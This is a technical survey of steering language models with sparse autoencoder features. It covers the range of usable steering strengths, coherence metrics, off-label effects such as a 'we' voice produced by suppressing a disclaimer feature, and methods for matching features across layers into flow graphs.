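Steering is usable when it is strong enough to have an effect but weak enough to keep the text coherent, a range often called the sweet spot. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure this range. The experimenters steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views, at nine factors between −20 and 20, and tested it on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU for general knowledge and PubMedQA for biomedical research. Accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The experimenters were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features. If these factors are multiples of the maximum activation, as they were in earlier work on the same model, then Golden Gate Claude, steered at ten times the maximum, was outside the sweet spot.

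Steering within the range kept the model competent but could also affect topics outside the feature's label. Raising the coefficient from −5 to 5 on a feature for anti-abortion views made the model choose anti-immigration answers 21.6% more often, while steering a feature for immigration itself changed that rate by only 3.9%.

In small open models, steering seems to start damaging the text when the coefficient is somewhere between a quarter and half of the residual norm. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared the variety of vocabulary in steered text with that in unsteered answers to the same prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, a coefficient of 10, or 29% of the mean norm, made the vocabulary slightly more varied. In Gemma 2 2B, steering one feature at −200, a quarter of the mean norm, left the variety almost unchanged, but −400, about half the norm, reduced it to 36% of the unsteered level. The boundary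 is only approximate, because these cases involve different features and prompts, and a few unusually long vectors may inflate the mean norms. It agrees with the Eiffel Tower experiment, where the best coefficient was about half the typical norm and already caused clear damage.

The experimenter measured the damage by running the best coefficient on 400 prompts and having a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 2. The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. An unsteered model told to mention the tower in every answer averaged 1.55 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero whenever any of them is zero, averaged 0.44 for the steered model and 1.67 for the unsteered one.

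How badly a given coefficient damages the text depends partly on the sampling settings. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which favours likelier tokens, and penalising repeated tokens made the steered answers more fluent without reducing mentions of the tower.

The same pattern appears with steering vectors that don't come from SAEs. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built difference-of-means vectors for 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to narcissism, and added them at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients from 1 to 20. In GPT-4.1's ratings of the answers, expression of the behaviour peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout the range. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

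This seems to conflict with the S-shaped curve of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which the concept stays present at high strength, but the difference may come mostly from the judges' instructions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to count any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A string of "happiness laughter ecstatic" counts as joy under that rule, but a judge asked how well an answer expresses a trait would probably score it low.

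Some features tolerate stronger steering than others. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs in which a fifth of the features, the high-level ones, are meant to capture the subject of a passage and the rest its local details. An extra loss trains the high-level features to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens and different activations in unrelated texts. One of these SAEs reads the same layer of Gemma 2 2B as the SAE that contains the London feature, and is about the same size.

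Bhalla and colleagues steered with 30 features and had Llama 3.3 70B grade whether the intended concept appeared and whether the text was coherent. The high-level features gave a better combination of the two than features from existing SAEs. They took effect at lower strengths and still changed the subject of the text at high ones, where ordinary SAE features often made the model repeat single tokens. The researchers suggest that this is because steering holds a feature active at every position, which is normal for a feature that stays active throughout a passage but not for one that is active only on the word "The" at the start of a sentence. If they are right, an ordinary SAE feature that stays active over long passages should also tolerate strong steering.

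### Self-correction at intermediate strength

A steered model reads its own text as it writes, and sometimes it breaks off to correct it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering them with unrelated SAE features. In one case, they amplified a feature for body positions while Llama 3.3 70B explained how to calculate a probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again with a mostly correct explanation. The steering stayed on throughout, and the second attempt still contained a stray reference to optics.

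Researchers tuned the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models did this in fewer than 1% of responses. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. Size may not explain the difference between models, because they also differ in architecture and training.

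In a separate run, McKenzie and colleagues found that self-correction peaked at a steering strength slightly below the tuned one. Weaker steering gave the model less to correct, and stronger steering pushed it into repetition before it could recover. The run applied the same strengths to every feature, so each strength was too high for some and too low for others, and successful corrections reached only about 1%.

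Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, even if it does not detect the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic response as if it had written it. The copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and improved its response in about 95% of those. In the matching comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and improved its response in about half of those. Active steering therefore makes corrections rarer and less likely to improve the response.

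The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 successful corrections and scored the relevance of the steered model's continuation. The score was 8.7 with no preceding answer, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from the unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own corrected text. Having on-topic text to continue accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the corrective wording is a stronger cue than an ordinary on-topic passage, or because the model counteracts the steering internally, but the experiment doesn't show which.

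The output depends on the text already generated as well as on the coefficient, and that text can either reinforce the steering or counteract it. A few words about London make more words about London more likely, but a paragraph that obviously fails to answer the question can also cause a large model to return to it. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so this resistance would be more common than the figures indicate if models also returned to the topic without saying so.

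### The effect of the layer

In Llama 3.1 8B, the norm of the residual stream is roughly proportional to the layer number, so the same coefficient gives a stronger relative push in an early layer than in a late one. The choice of layer also affects which tokens change. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered early layers, tokens still became more or less likely as predicted, but fewer of them were related to the concept. Steering middle and late layers produced words closer to its meaning.

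The best layer for steering need not be the one the vector came from. For Llama 3.3 70B, McKenzie and colleagues used an SAE trained on layer 50 of 80, but added its decoder vectors at layer 33 because this gave better text. In Gemma 2 27B, they compared layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22, where self-correction was more frequent. The rates they report are therefore specific to the layer as well as the model.

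The effect of steering also depends on where within a layer the vector is added. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards six personas, including an evil one and a humorous one. Adding the vector to the output of a particular attention block, at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, strongly increased most traits, while adding it to the output of an MLP block had little effect. Steering only three attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, changed the persona with less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. The experiments tested traits of style and character, so the results may not carry over to topics like London.

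### How researchers measure coherence, and what the measures miss

The range of coefficients that steer a model without breaking its text depends on how a study detects broken text, and every common method misses some of it. The method that takes the least compute is a set of rules for repetition. The detector that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined flags a completion if it has fewer than 20 characters or repeats the same word six times in a row or the same character 21 times in a row, so it can miss a completion that repeats a whole sentence.

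Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found this in Qwen3-1.7B. With one feature at a coefficient of 500, the detector flagged none of 96 completions, though many of them kept repeating phrases like "I ponder on the nature of self-examination". To catch such cases, they used the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The city of London, the city of London" has four different words out of eight, so its ratio is 0.5. The ratio for steered completions was 46% of the ratio for unsteered ones. They counted a completion as intact if its ratio was above 0.60 and it had no repeated sequence of five words. Only 12 of the 96 steered completions were intact, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

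The mismatch was greatest when they amplified three features together at the same coefficient. The detector's rate of broken text was still 0%, but lexical diversity was 35% of normal and no completion was intact. Earlier reports of coherent text at high strength are therefore hard to trust if they rely only on rules like the detector's.

Lexical diversity also misses some failures, because varied text can be nonsense. Another check is to run the steered text through the unsteered model and measure how improbable each token is under that model, usually expressed as perplexity. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed the same three features together, a recipe for tomato soup kept its layout but had codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of real content. Perplexity detected this failure, which the repetition rules mostly missed.

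Improbability is a poor guide to fluency in other cases. A fluent answer that brings the Eiffel Tower into a list of business ideas is also improbable under the unsteered model, because steering is meant to produce text that the unsteered model would be unlikely to write. Looping text can be probable, because the next repetition is easy to predict. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, improbable text tended to be less fluent but to mention the tower more.

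Standard benchmarks can fail to detect the collapse in coherence. Izawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate the coherence of their persona-steered answers from 0 to 100, and also ran three conventional tests. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at steering strengths where the text had already become incoherent. Perplexity did not reliably track coherence. Scores on an instruction-following test declined modestly, but only after coherence had begun to collapse. Coherence fell more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it, but this difference did not appear in the MMLU scores.

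A multiple-choice question probably hides the problem because it needs only a short answer, which leaves little room for errors to build up from one token to the next. Izawa and colleagues also steered only the response, so the model could read each question undisturbed. Anthropic steered the question as well, which may be why its benchmark scores did fall at high factors. Even so, the range from −5 to 5 is where Claude 3 Sonnet could still answer such questions, and it may have written good prose only in a narrower range.

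The remaining option is to use a language model as a judge, which can assess a whole answer but depends on its instructions. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from the judge counting words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and it mostly disappeared once the instructions included examples of what not to count. The judge in the Eiffel Tower experiment was too strict and sometimes did not count a mention of Paris or of a large metal structure. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that also gave credit for gradual returns to the topic, but dropped it after human raters gave its top-scoring samples an average of 3.3, compared with the judge's 8.2.

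## When strong steering departs from the feature's label

Steered text can stay coherent and still be about something the feature's label does not mention. Someone who reads a few samples may notice such a theme or only imagine one, so it helps to measure how steering with the feature changes the text.

### Measuring a feature's effect with the SAE

Chalnev and colleagues did this for every feature in their SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, the steered model wrote 896 completions of 32 tokens from openings such as "Last night", and the researchers compared them with text from the unsteered model. They fed the finished texts back through the model as far as layer 12, ran the SAE's encoder $f$ on the states there, and averaged each feature's activation over all texts and positions. The effect of steering is the difference between the two averages:

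$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)] .$$

The vector $y$ has one entry for each of the 16,384 features. Each entry depends on both how often and how strongly the feature is active. A rise of 1.4 could come from an activation of 20 on an extra 7% of tokens, or from an activation of 2 on an extra 70%.

If a label describes what a feature does to the output, steering with the feature should produce text that activates the same feature. The wedding feature, number 4230, passes this test. Steering with it raised a feature for wedding invitations and venues by 2.42 and the wedding feature itself by 2.35. Features for marriage, family visits and famous couples rose much less.

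Feature 12904, which is active on months that follow a day, isn't among its own ten largest effects. Seven of the ten are features for digits, such as the number two (up 1.38), the last digit of a year (0.98) and the third digit of a year in the 2000s (0.98). Another is for the space before a number (1.31).

A year naturally follows a day and a month, and steering brings out only this part of the feature's role. Adding the feature's vector at some other position can only affect what comes afterwards, since it can't turn the token there into a month. The "say" feature, number 15874, behaves the same way. Steering with it raised features for "hello" (0.82) and for the quotation mark that opens a speech (0.48), both of which often come after "say".

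The largest entry in $y$ may have little to do with the feature being steered. For the month feature, the largest entry belongs to feature 6810 (up 4.58), which is active on 45% of all tokens and has no clear pattern. Feature 6810 also has the largest entry for "say". Chalnev and colleagues fitted a linear model to the effects of 50,000 steering vectors, and in that model feature 6810 and another very common feature have large positive intercepts. This suggests that steering in almost any direction raises both of them. A fairer measure of one feature's own effect would subtract the average effect of steering many other features.

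### Input scores and output scores

The month feature is a single hand-picked case. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured the same kind of mismatch in 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200 features respectively.

Arad and colleagues began with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to an internal vector, skipping the layers in between. When applied to a decoder vector, it scores every token in the vocabulary. They kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens as the feature's list $L$.

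The input score compares this list with the texts that activate the feature. From each of 20 to 100 strongly activating sentences, they took the token with the highest activation. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|} .$$

For the output score, they steered the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and looked at its prediction for the next token. They raised the feature's activation by ten times that of the most active feature on the prompt, which is strong steering. If the best-placed token from $L$ has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

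$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}} .$$

For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracket is almost exactly 1, so an output score of 0.81 means steering raised the probability of one of the listed tokens by about 81 percentage points.

A feature in layer 22 with "hair" and its variants on its list has this output score and an input score of zero. Steering with it at a good strength made the model write about a girl in a crowd with messy hair, and steering at a higher strength produced "hair hair hair". A feature in layer 8 with "primary" on its list has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Weak steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering produced "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". The month feature also made the model write as though the previous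 word had been a month, but the text was more readable.

Few features scored high on both measures. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is close to the halfway point, so there is no reason to expect a typical feature's label there to match its effect on the output.

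Arad and colleagues also found that features with high output scores steer better. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a completion from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This result is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list. AxBench is a more independent check because it scores the text against a described concept. On AxBench, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average score at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best for steering towards it.

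### Labels written from the output

If a label based on activating texts is a poor guide to a feature's effect, one could write the label from the effect instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways to do this. In VocabProj, GPT-4o mini describes the feature from its highest and lowest tokens under the logit lens. TokenChange clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random passages, and the same model describes it from the tokens whose logits changed most. The researchers compared both with the usual labels, written from the texts that activate a feature most, on features from Gemma 2 2B, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small.

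They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. For the output test, they steered the model with the feature and separately with two random features, using three prompts at four strengths to generate twelve short texts per feature. GPT-4o mini then picked the set that best matched the description, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

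The usual labels did better on the input test, and the output-based descriptions did better on the output test. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set 49% of the time with the usual labels, 57% with VocabProj and 55% with TokenChange. If the judge guessed whenever a description gave no useful clue, the usual label helped for about 24% of the features and a VocabProj description for about 35%. For most features, then, neither kind of description was much use in recognising the steered text. This may be partly due to the texts, which were at most 25 tokens long, or to the judge.

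Descriptions did best on both tests when they combined evidence from the text that activates a feature with evidence from amplifying it. For example, one feature is active mainly in sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it promotes the idea of war. Neither observation describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

VocabProj describes features without running the model on any text, yet its descriptions match steered output better than the usual labels do. At least part of the off-label output therefore comes from information already in the decoder vector, not only from pushing the model into an odd state.

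### A disclaimer feature and a "we" voice

The discussion so far covers one effect per feature, but that effect may change with steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that checking a label at only one strength can miss a mode switch, a change to a different but still coherent kind of output. Their clearest example is feature 3997 at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

This model nearly always answers questions about what fascinates it by saying that, as a language model, it doesn't experience fascination. Feature 3997 is strongly active on such answers, and its label describes AI self-disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered it on three introspective prompts and sampled 12 answers per prompt at each coefficient. They counted an answer as having a "we" voice if its first three sentences had at least two first-person plural pronouns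 and more of these than first-person singular pronouns.

| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers with a "we" voice |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 3% | 100% |
| −200 | 61% | 100% |
| −100 | 78% | 86% |
| 0 | 97% | 6% |
| +200 | 97% | 0% |
| +400 | 56% | 0% |

At −200, the model wrote sentences such as "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". Its vocabulary was 98% as varied as without steering, and 89% of its answers had no repeated phrases. At ±400 the text became very repetitive, so the disclaimer rates in those rows mean little.

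At a coefficient of −200, every answer has the "we" voice and 61% still contain a disclaimer, so most answers have both. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore overstate the result when they describe the voice as replacing the disclaimer. The drop in disclaimers is expected from the feature's label, since a negative coefficient suppresses the feature, but the "we" voice is not.

The formula for steered probabilities may explain the "we" voice. A negative coefficient reverses the sign of every token's gain, so it favours the tokens that the feature normally suppresses. If the feature promotes "I" in sentences like "As an AI, I don't have feelings" and suppresses "we", subtracting it would shift the model from "I" to "we". The shift would then be evidence about the feature's direction, but hardly evidence of a hidden second topic. This would also explain why the "we" voice already appears in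 86% of answers at a coefficient of −100, which is only about 13% of the mean norm at that layer.

### The less convincing case in Qwen

In Qwen3-1.7B the departure from the label is larger but the text is worse. Feature 26221 is also labelled as an AI self-disclaimer, but amplifying it made disclaimers less common. On eight questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you sentient?", the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 87.5% to 34% at +500 and to zero at +1000. The model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher, and words from this register rose from 0.6 to 15 per 100. However, its answers at +500 mostly recycled the same phrases, even though they passed the repetition rules.

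The feature's original label may be inaccurate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed two instances of Claude Opus 4.7 the four answers that most activated the feature and asked them to describe the concept, without telling them where the answers came from. Both described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers, although half of the answers opened with one. If the feature represents introspective reflection, steering should produce roughly the contemplative voice that was observed. Two other instances read 12 steered answers, which covered recipes and car engines as well as introspective subjects, and both described a contemplative framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic". The activating texts may therefore have been contemplative already, and the original label may have described their opening phrase rather than their subject.

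Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then looked for other mode switches among the 50 features that best distinguished the introspective answers in Qwen. They generated 12,000 texts and applied a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged a feature if, somewhere in the sweep, the words typical of its top texts became much rarer while the output still passed two checks for coherence. It flagged one feature, but the steered text was single words separated by commas, which the repetition detector had missed.

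A second search ignored the typical words and ranked the outputs by how far their nouns had shifted from the unsteered text. For each of the ten most shifted outputs that passed the repetition check, two model judges looked for a coherent switch. In all twenty verdicts, they judged that the text had broken down.

The failure to find more cases doesn't show that mode switches are rare. At the coefficients that changed Qwen's style, its text was already repeating itself, so hardly any coherent output remained in which a switch could appear. The rule also detected only a loss of typical words. It would have rejected the philosopher because the typical words became more frequent and because the text was too improbable under the unsteered model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not run the search on Gemma or Llama, where steered text stays coherent over a wider range, and they did not estimate how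 common mode switches are.

### Suppressing three features at once

Steering several features together can also produce off-label output. Besides the disclaimer feature, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a feature for the philosophy of mind and one for wonder and the cosmos, whose decoder vectors are nearly perpendicular. In Qwen, suppressing any one of them at −500 left ordinary tasks intact, but suppressing all three at −500 replaced the content of the tomato soup recipe and of instructions for changing a tyre with invented codes.

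This happened in 7 of 72 completions. The researchers concluded that the model can do without any one of the features but needs at least some of them to fill a text with content.

Three vectors together make a larger push than one. The combined vector at −500 is about as long as a single one at −1000, so it should be compared with single features and random directions at −1000. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone at that strength produced invented codes in 1 of 90 completions, and 50 random directions produced them in 6 of 2,400. On the recipe prompt alone, the three features together produced invented codes in 4 of 12 completions, compared with 2 of 400 for the random directions.

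To test whether any three features that carry content would do the same, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried five other sets of three, chosen because they were active on ordinary tasks and their combined vectors were about equally long. None produced a code in 360 completions, but between 8% and 54% of their completions counted as broken under the repetition rules, compared with 4% for the original three. The kind of damage therefore depends on the direction of the combined vector, not just its length.

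The evidence is weaker that steering features jointly has an effect of its own. The confidence intervals for steering three features and for steering one with a push of equal size overlap slightly, and the seven cases come mostly from two prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing one feature with a push of equal size damaged ordinary tasks about as much as suppressing three. Vocabulary variety was 27% of normal with one feature and 30% with three, compared with 90% for a push of the same size in a random direction.

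In Gemma, amplifying three features together at a joint coefficient of +200 broke 58% of the answers to ordinary tasks, compared with 1.7% for random directions of equal size. One recipe began "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". A reader could still guess from this that the features had something to do with humans, whereas nothing in Qwen's codes suggests philosophy.

In Qwen, steering in random directions also changed what the model wrote about. When asked for a question that fascinates it, the steered model sometimes wrote about the origin of the universe or puzzles. Of 40 recipes from five of the random directions, 31 still had a normal structure and mentioned olive oil or tomatoes. Steering can therefore produce a new, coherent theme even when nobody would expect the direction to have any meaning.

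### Coffee, coffins and soccer

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to repeat the main results of Templeton and colleagues in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers. They reproduced the basic demonstration with a coffee feature in layer 18, which was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. Steering with it at a coefficient of 2 changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and a coefficient of −2 removed coffee from a sentence that the unsteered model had completed with it.

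Other features had misleading labels. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A Morocco feature was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and a feature supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences was active on photographic exposure too. Suppressing the exposure feature in a passage about camera settings made the model write about "the way a picture looks".

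In these cases, the effect of steering did not match the feature's label, but it did match the texts that activated the feature. Testing the feature on a few more sentences was enough to show that the label was wrong. Some labels would be wrong whatever effect steering had on the output. For example, a feature in layer 15 has a label about climate change but is active on almost 97% of all tokens.

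Steering itself failed in other examples. With the prompt "My favorite sport is", the unsteered model chose baseball. A tennis feature changed the answer to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at 5. At 6 and 8, the model wrote hot tea first and mentioned coffee afterwards, and by 8 its grammar had begun to deteriorate. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10.

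Ronge and colleagues take such failures as a warning against relying on features to control a model. That seems right, since a safety measure shouldn't replace tennis with soccer. But the examples are much weaker evidence about what the features contain. Each is a single completion of 70 tokens with a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0.5, so a small change in the probabilities can switch the model from one sport to another. The study didn't steer with random directions, which would have shown how often that happens. The robin example is more persuasive because the robin appeared at three steering strengths. But a robin is a very common answer to a request for a bird, and a general bird component in the feature would favour it over the less obvious pigeon.

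### Missed content or an unnatural state

An off-label theme may be content that the feature's direction represents but the label omits. Alternatively, strong steering may have pushed the model into states that never occur when it processes ordinary text. In that case, the theme reflects how the model happens to behave in those states and is weak evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

If the theme is part of the feature's content that the label missed, weaker steering should also produce it, though less often, and the probability of its words should rise steadily with the coefficient. If the theme comes from an unnatural state, it should appear only when steering is far outside the normal range, probably near the point where the text becomes incoherent. The "we" voice in Gemma looks like missed content, since it is nearly complete at an eighth of the norm. The coffee feature's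 turn to tea looks more like the start of incoherence.

The readings also imply different results for other directions. Random directions and unrelated features of equal size shouldn't produce the same content if it belongs to this particular feature and the label missed it, but many of them should if the content is a general fallback of the model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's controls are the best available template for such a test, but they applied the controls to broken text and do not report how often random directions produce the "we" voice.

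An output can pass this test, and so be specific to a direction, without being part of what the direction represents. Qwen's invented product codes appear almost only when one set of features is suppressed, but it would be odd if those features, which are for philosophy and wonder, represented product codes. A more natural explanation is that the suppression removes something the model needs, and the model then outputs whatever it still can.

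The deciding evidence must therefore come from ordinary text. If a theme is part of a feature's content, it should appear in the passages that activate the feature or in the words that follow them. The month feature meets this condition because years come right after the months. A further test is to set the feature to zero in passages where it is naturally active. If the feature promotes years, their digits should become less likely after "1st of January", but if the theme arises only in unnatural states, removing the feature should make no difference. Ronge and colleagues came close to this test in the coffin and camera examples, where suppression removed exactly the words that the mistaken labels had left out. However, their coefficients of −20 and −10 may have pushed the activations well below zero, so these were not quite tests of normal use.

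## How features are matched across layers to build a flow graph

Each layer of Gemma 2 2B has its own SAE, and the order of the features in an SAE's dictionary is arbitrary. The London feature is number 14455 at layer 12, but feature 14455 at layer 11 may be unrelated to it. Tracing the London feature back to layer 11 therefore requires deciding which feature there is the same or most similar. Two features could count as the same because they are active on the same tokens or because they point in the same direction, and these criteria lead to different methods.

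### Matching by activations

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared features by when they are active. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and correlated the activations of every feature with those of every feature in the next layer, about 6 billion pairs. They treated two features as the same if their correlation was at least 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading pairs of feature labels and judging whether the two labels meant the same thing.

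In one chain, Balcells and colleagues follow a feature for the word "panic" through layers 0 to 5. Its label at layer 4 is "a sense of urgency or crisis", but the correlations between neighbouring layers are all at least 0.96, so the difference is probably in the label rather than the feature. They used such mismatches to find labelling mistakes. For example, a feature labelled as being about padding or cushioning was actually active on the words "pad" and "pads".

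With this strict threshold, more than half of the features at each layer appear or disappear, rising to 80% in the later layers. Many of them are still related to features in other layers. For example, a lamb feature at layer 2 is almost never active unless two layer-1 features are also active, one for sheep and one for the word "Lamb". In another case, a general "evidence" feature leads to a later one specific to evidence in court.

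The method needs a lot of text because most features are rarely active. Even with 10 million tokens, 86% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together ten times or fewer. Balcells and colleagues also tried comparing decoder vectors, which needs no text, but dropped it after unpromising early results. They suspected that the organisation of the residual stream changes from layer to layer.

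### Matching by weights

Comparing decoder vectors is a reasonable way to match features across layers because the residual stream is a running sum. A direction normally carries over to the next layer, so two SAEs trained on neighbouring layers should learn nearly the same decoder vector for it.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, looked for a one-to-one pairing of all features in two layers, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Their method minimises the total squared distance between the SAE weights of paired features. For decoder vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so minimising the total squared distance is the same as maximising the sum of the cosines.

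They also "folded" each feature's JumpReLU threshold into its weights, multiplying the decoder vector by the threshold and dividing the encoder weights by it. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but gives each decoder vector a length that reflects how strongly the feature must activate to pass its threshold, which matters because the states get longer from layer to layer. For decoder vectors, the best pairing now maximises the sum of $\theta_a\theta_b\cos(d_a,d_b)$, where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the two thresholds, so features with high thresholds count for more.

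A language model checked each pair by comparing the two features' labels and rating their meanings as the same, possibly the same or different. Folding improved these ratings. Almost no pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, and the share that did began to rise only after layer 10.

A one-to-one pairing can force a feature away from its best match. Suppose features X and Y at one layer have these cosines with features a and b at the layer before:

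| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both X and Y are closest to a. The method matches X to b and Y to a because this pairing gives a sum of 1.35, which is higher than the 1.00 from pairing X with a and Y with b. This could easily happen when a general feature splits into two specific ones.

Laptev and colleagues dropped the one-to-one rule and matched each feature to the candidate with the highest cosine similarity, so two features can share a predecessor. They tested the methods by using the matches between layers 14 and 15 to predict the layer 15 state from layer 14 features. Plain cosine matching explained more of the variance than any one-to-one pairing. In this test, folding made little difference to which pairs the one-to-one method found, though it helped put the activations on the right scale.

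### Learning shared features from the start

Instead of matching separate dictionaries, one could train a single dictionary on all layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, did this with a crosscoder, which gives each feature a single activation for the whole model but a separate decoder vector at each layer. If $h_l$ is the state at layer $l$,

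$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^{l}_{\text{enc}}h_l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_l = W^{l}_{\text{dec}}z + b^{l}_{\text{dec}} .$$

A crosscoder feature is the same feature at every layer by construction. In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder feature's decoder vectors can point in different directions at different layers. For most features, the directions were much more stable than chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. This is a problem for cosine matching, because the model may keep a concept but represent it in a new direction. The results are preliminary, and the researchers asked readers to treat them like a talk at a lab meeting.

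In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) instead trained one ordinary SAE, the multi-layer SAE, on the states from every layer, so each feature keeps the same direction throughout the model. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones. Over many tokens, features were active at several layers, but on any single token a feature was often active at only one. Features spanned more layers in larger models, where the states at neighbouring layers are also more alike.

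Crosscoders may have a similar problem. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that a standard crosscoder spreads a feature's decoder weights over many layers, but only one or two layers on average drive the feature's activation. It proposes hiding random layers during training and restricting how freely the weights can vary between layers. In four small models, including Gemma 2 2B, this cut reconstruction error by 25–50% and roughly doubled a measure of how consistently the layers indicate when a feature is active.

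Feature 14455 belongs to one particular SAE, so none of these dictionaries contains it. Tracing it and using Neuronpedia's existing labels for the other layers still requires matching separate dictionaries.

### The flow-graph algorithm

A flow graph extends cosine matching to the blocks inside each layer. A feature in the state after layer $L$ could have come from the previous state, the attention output or the MLP output. For a residual-stream feature at layer $L$, the procedure of Laptev and colleagues is:

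1. Take the feature's decoder vector $f$, scaled to length 1.
2. Compute its cosine with every decoder vector in three other SAEs: the one for the residual stream after layer $L-1$, the one for the MLP output of layer $L$, and the one for the attention output of layer $L$.
3. Keep the best match in each. Its score is $s^{(P)} = \max_k f\cdot d_k^{(P)}$, where $P$ is R for the residual stream, M for the MLP or A for attention.
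4. Use the three scores to judge where the feature came from.
5. Move to the best match in the previous residual stream and repeat, down to layer 0.

The same search can run forwards to layer 25. Laptev and colleagues distinguish four cases in step 4:

| Score with previous residual stream | Score with MLP or attention | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over from the previous layer |
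| High | At least one high | Processed: already present, then changed by a block |
| Low | At least one high | Newborn: created by a block |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained by cosine matching |

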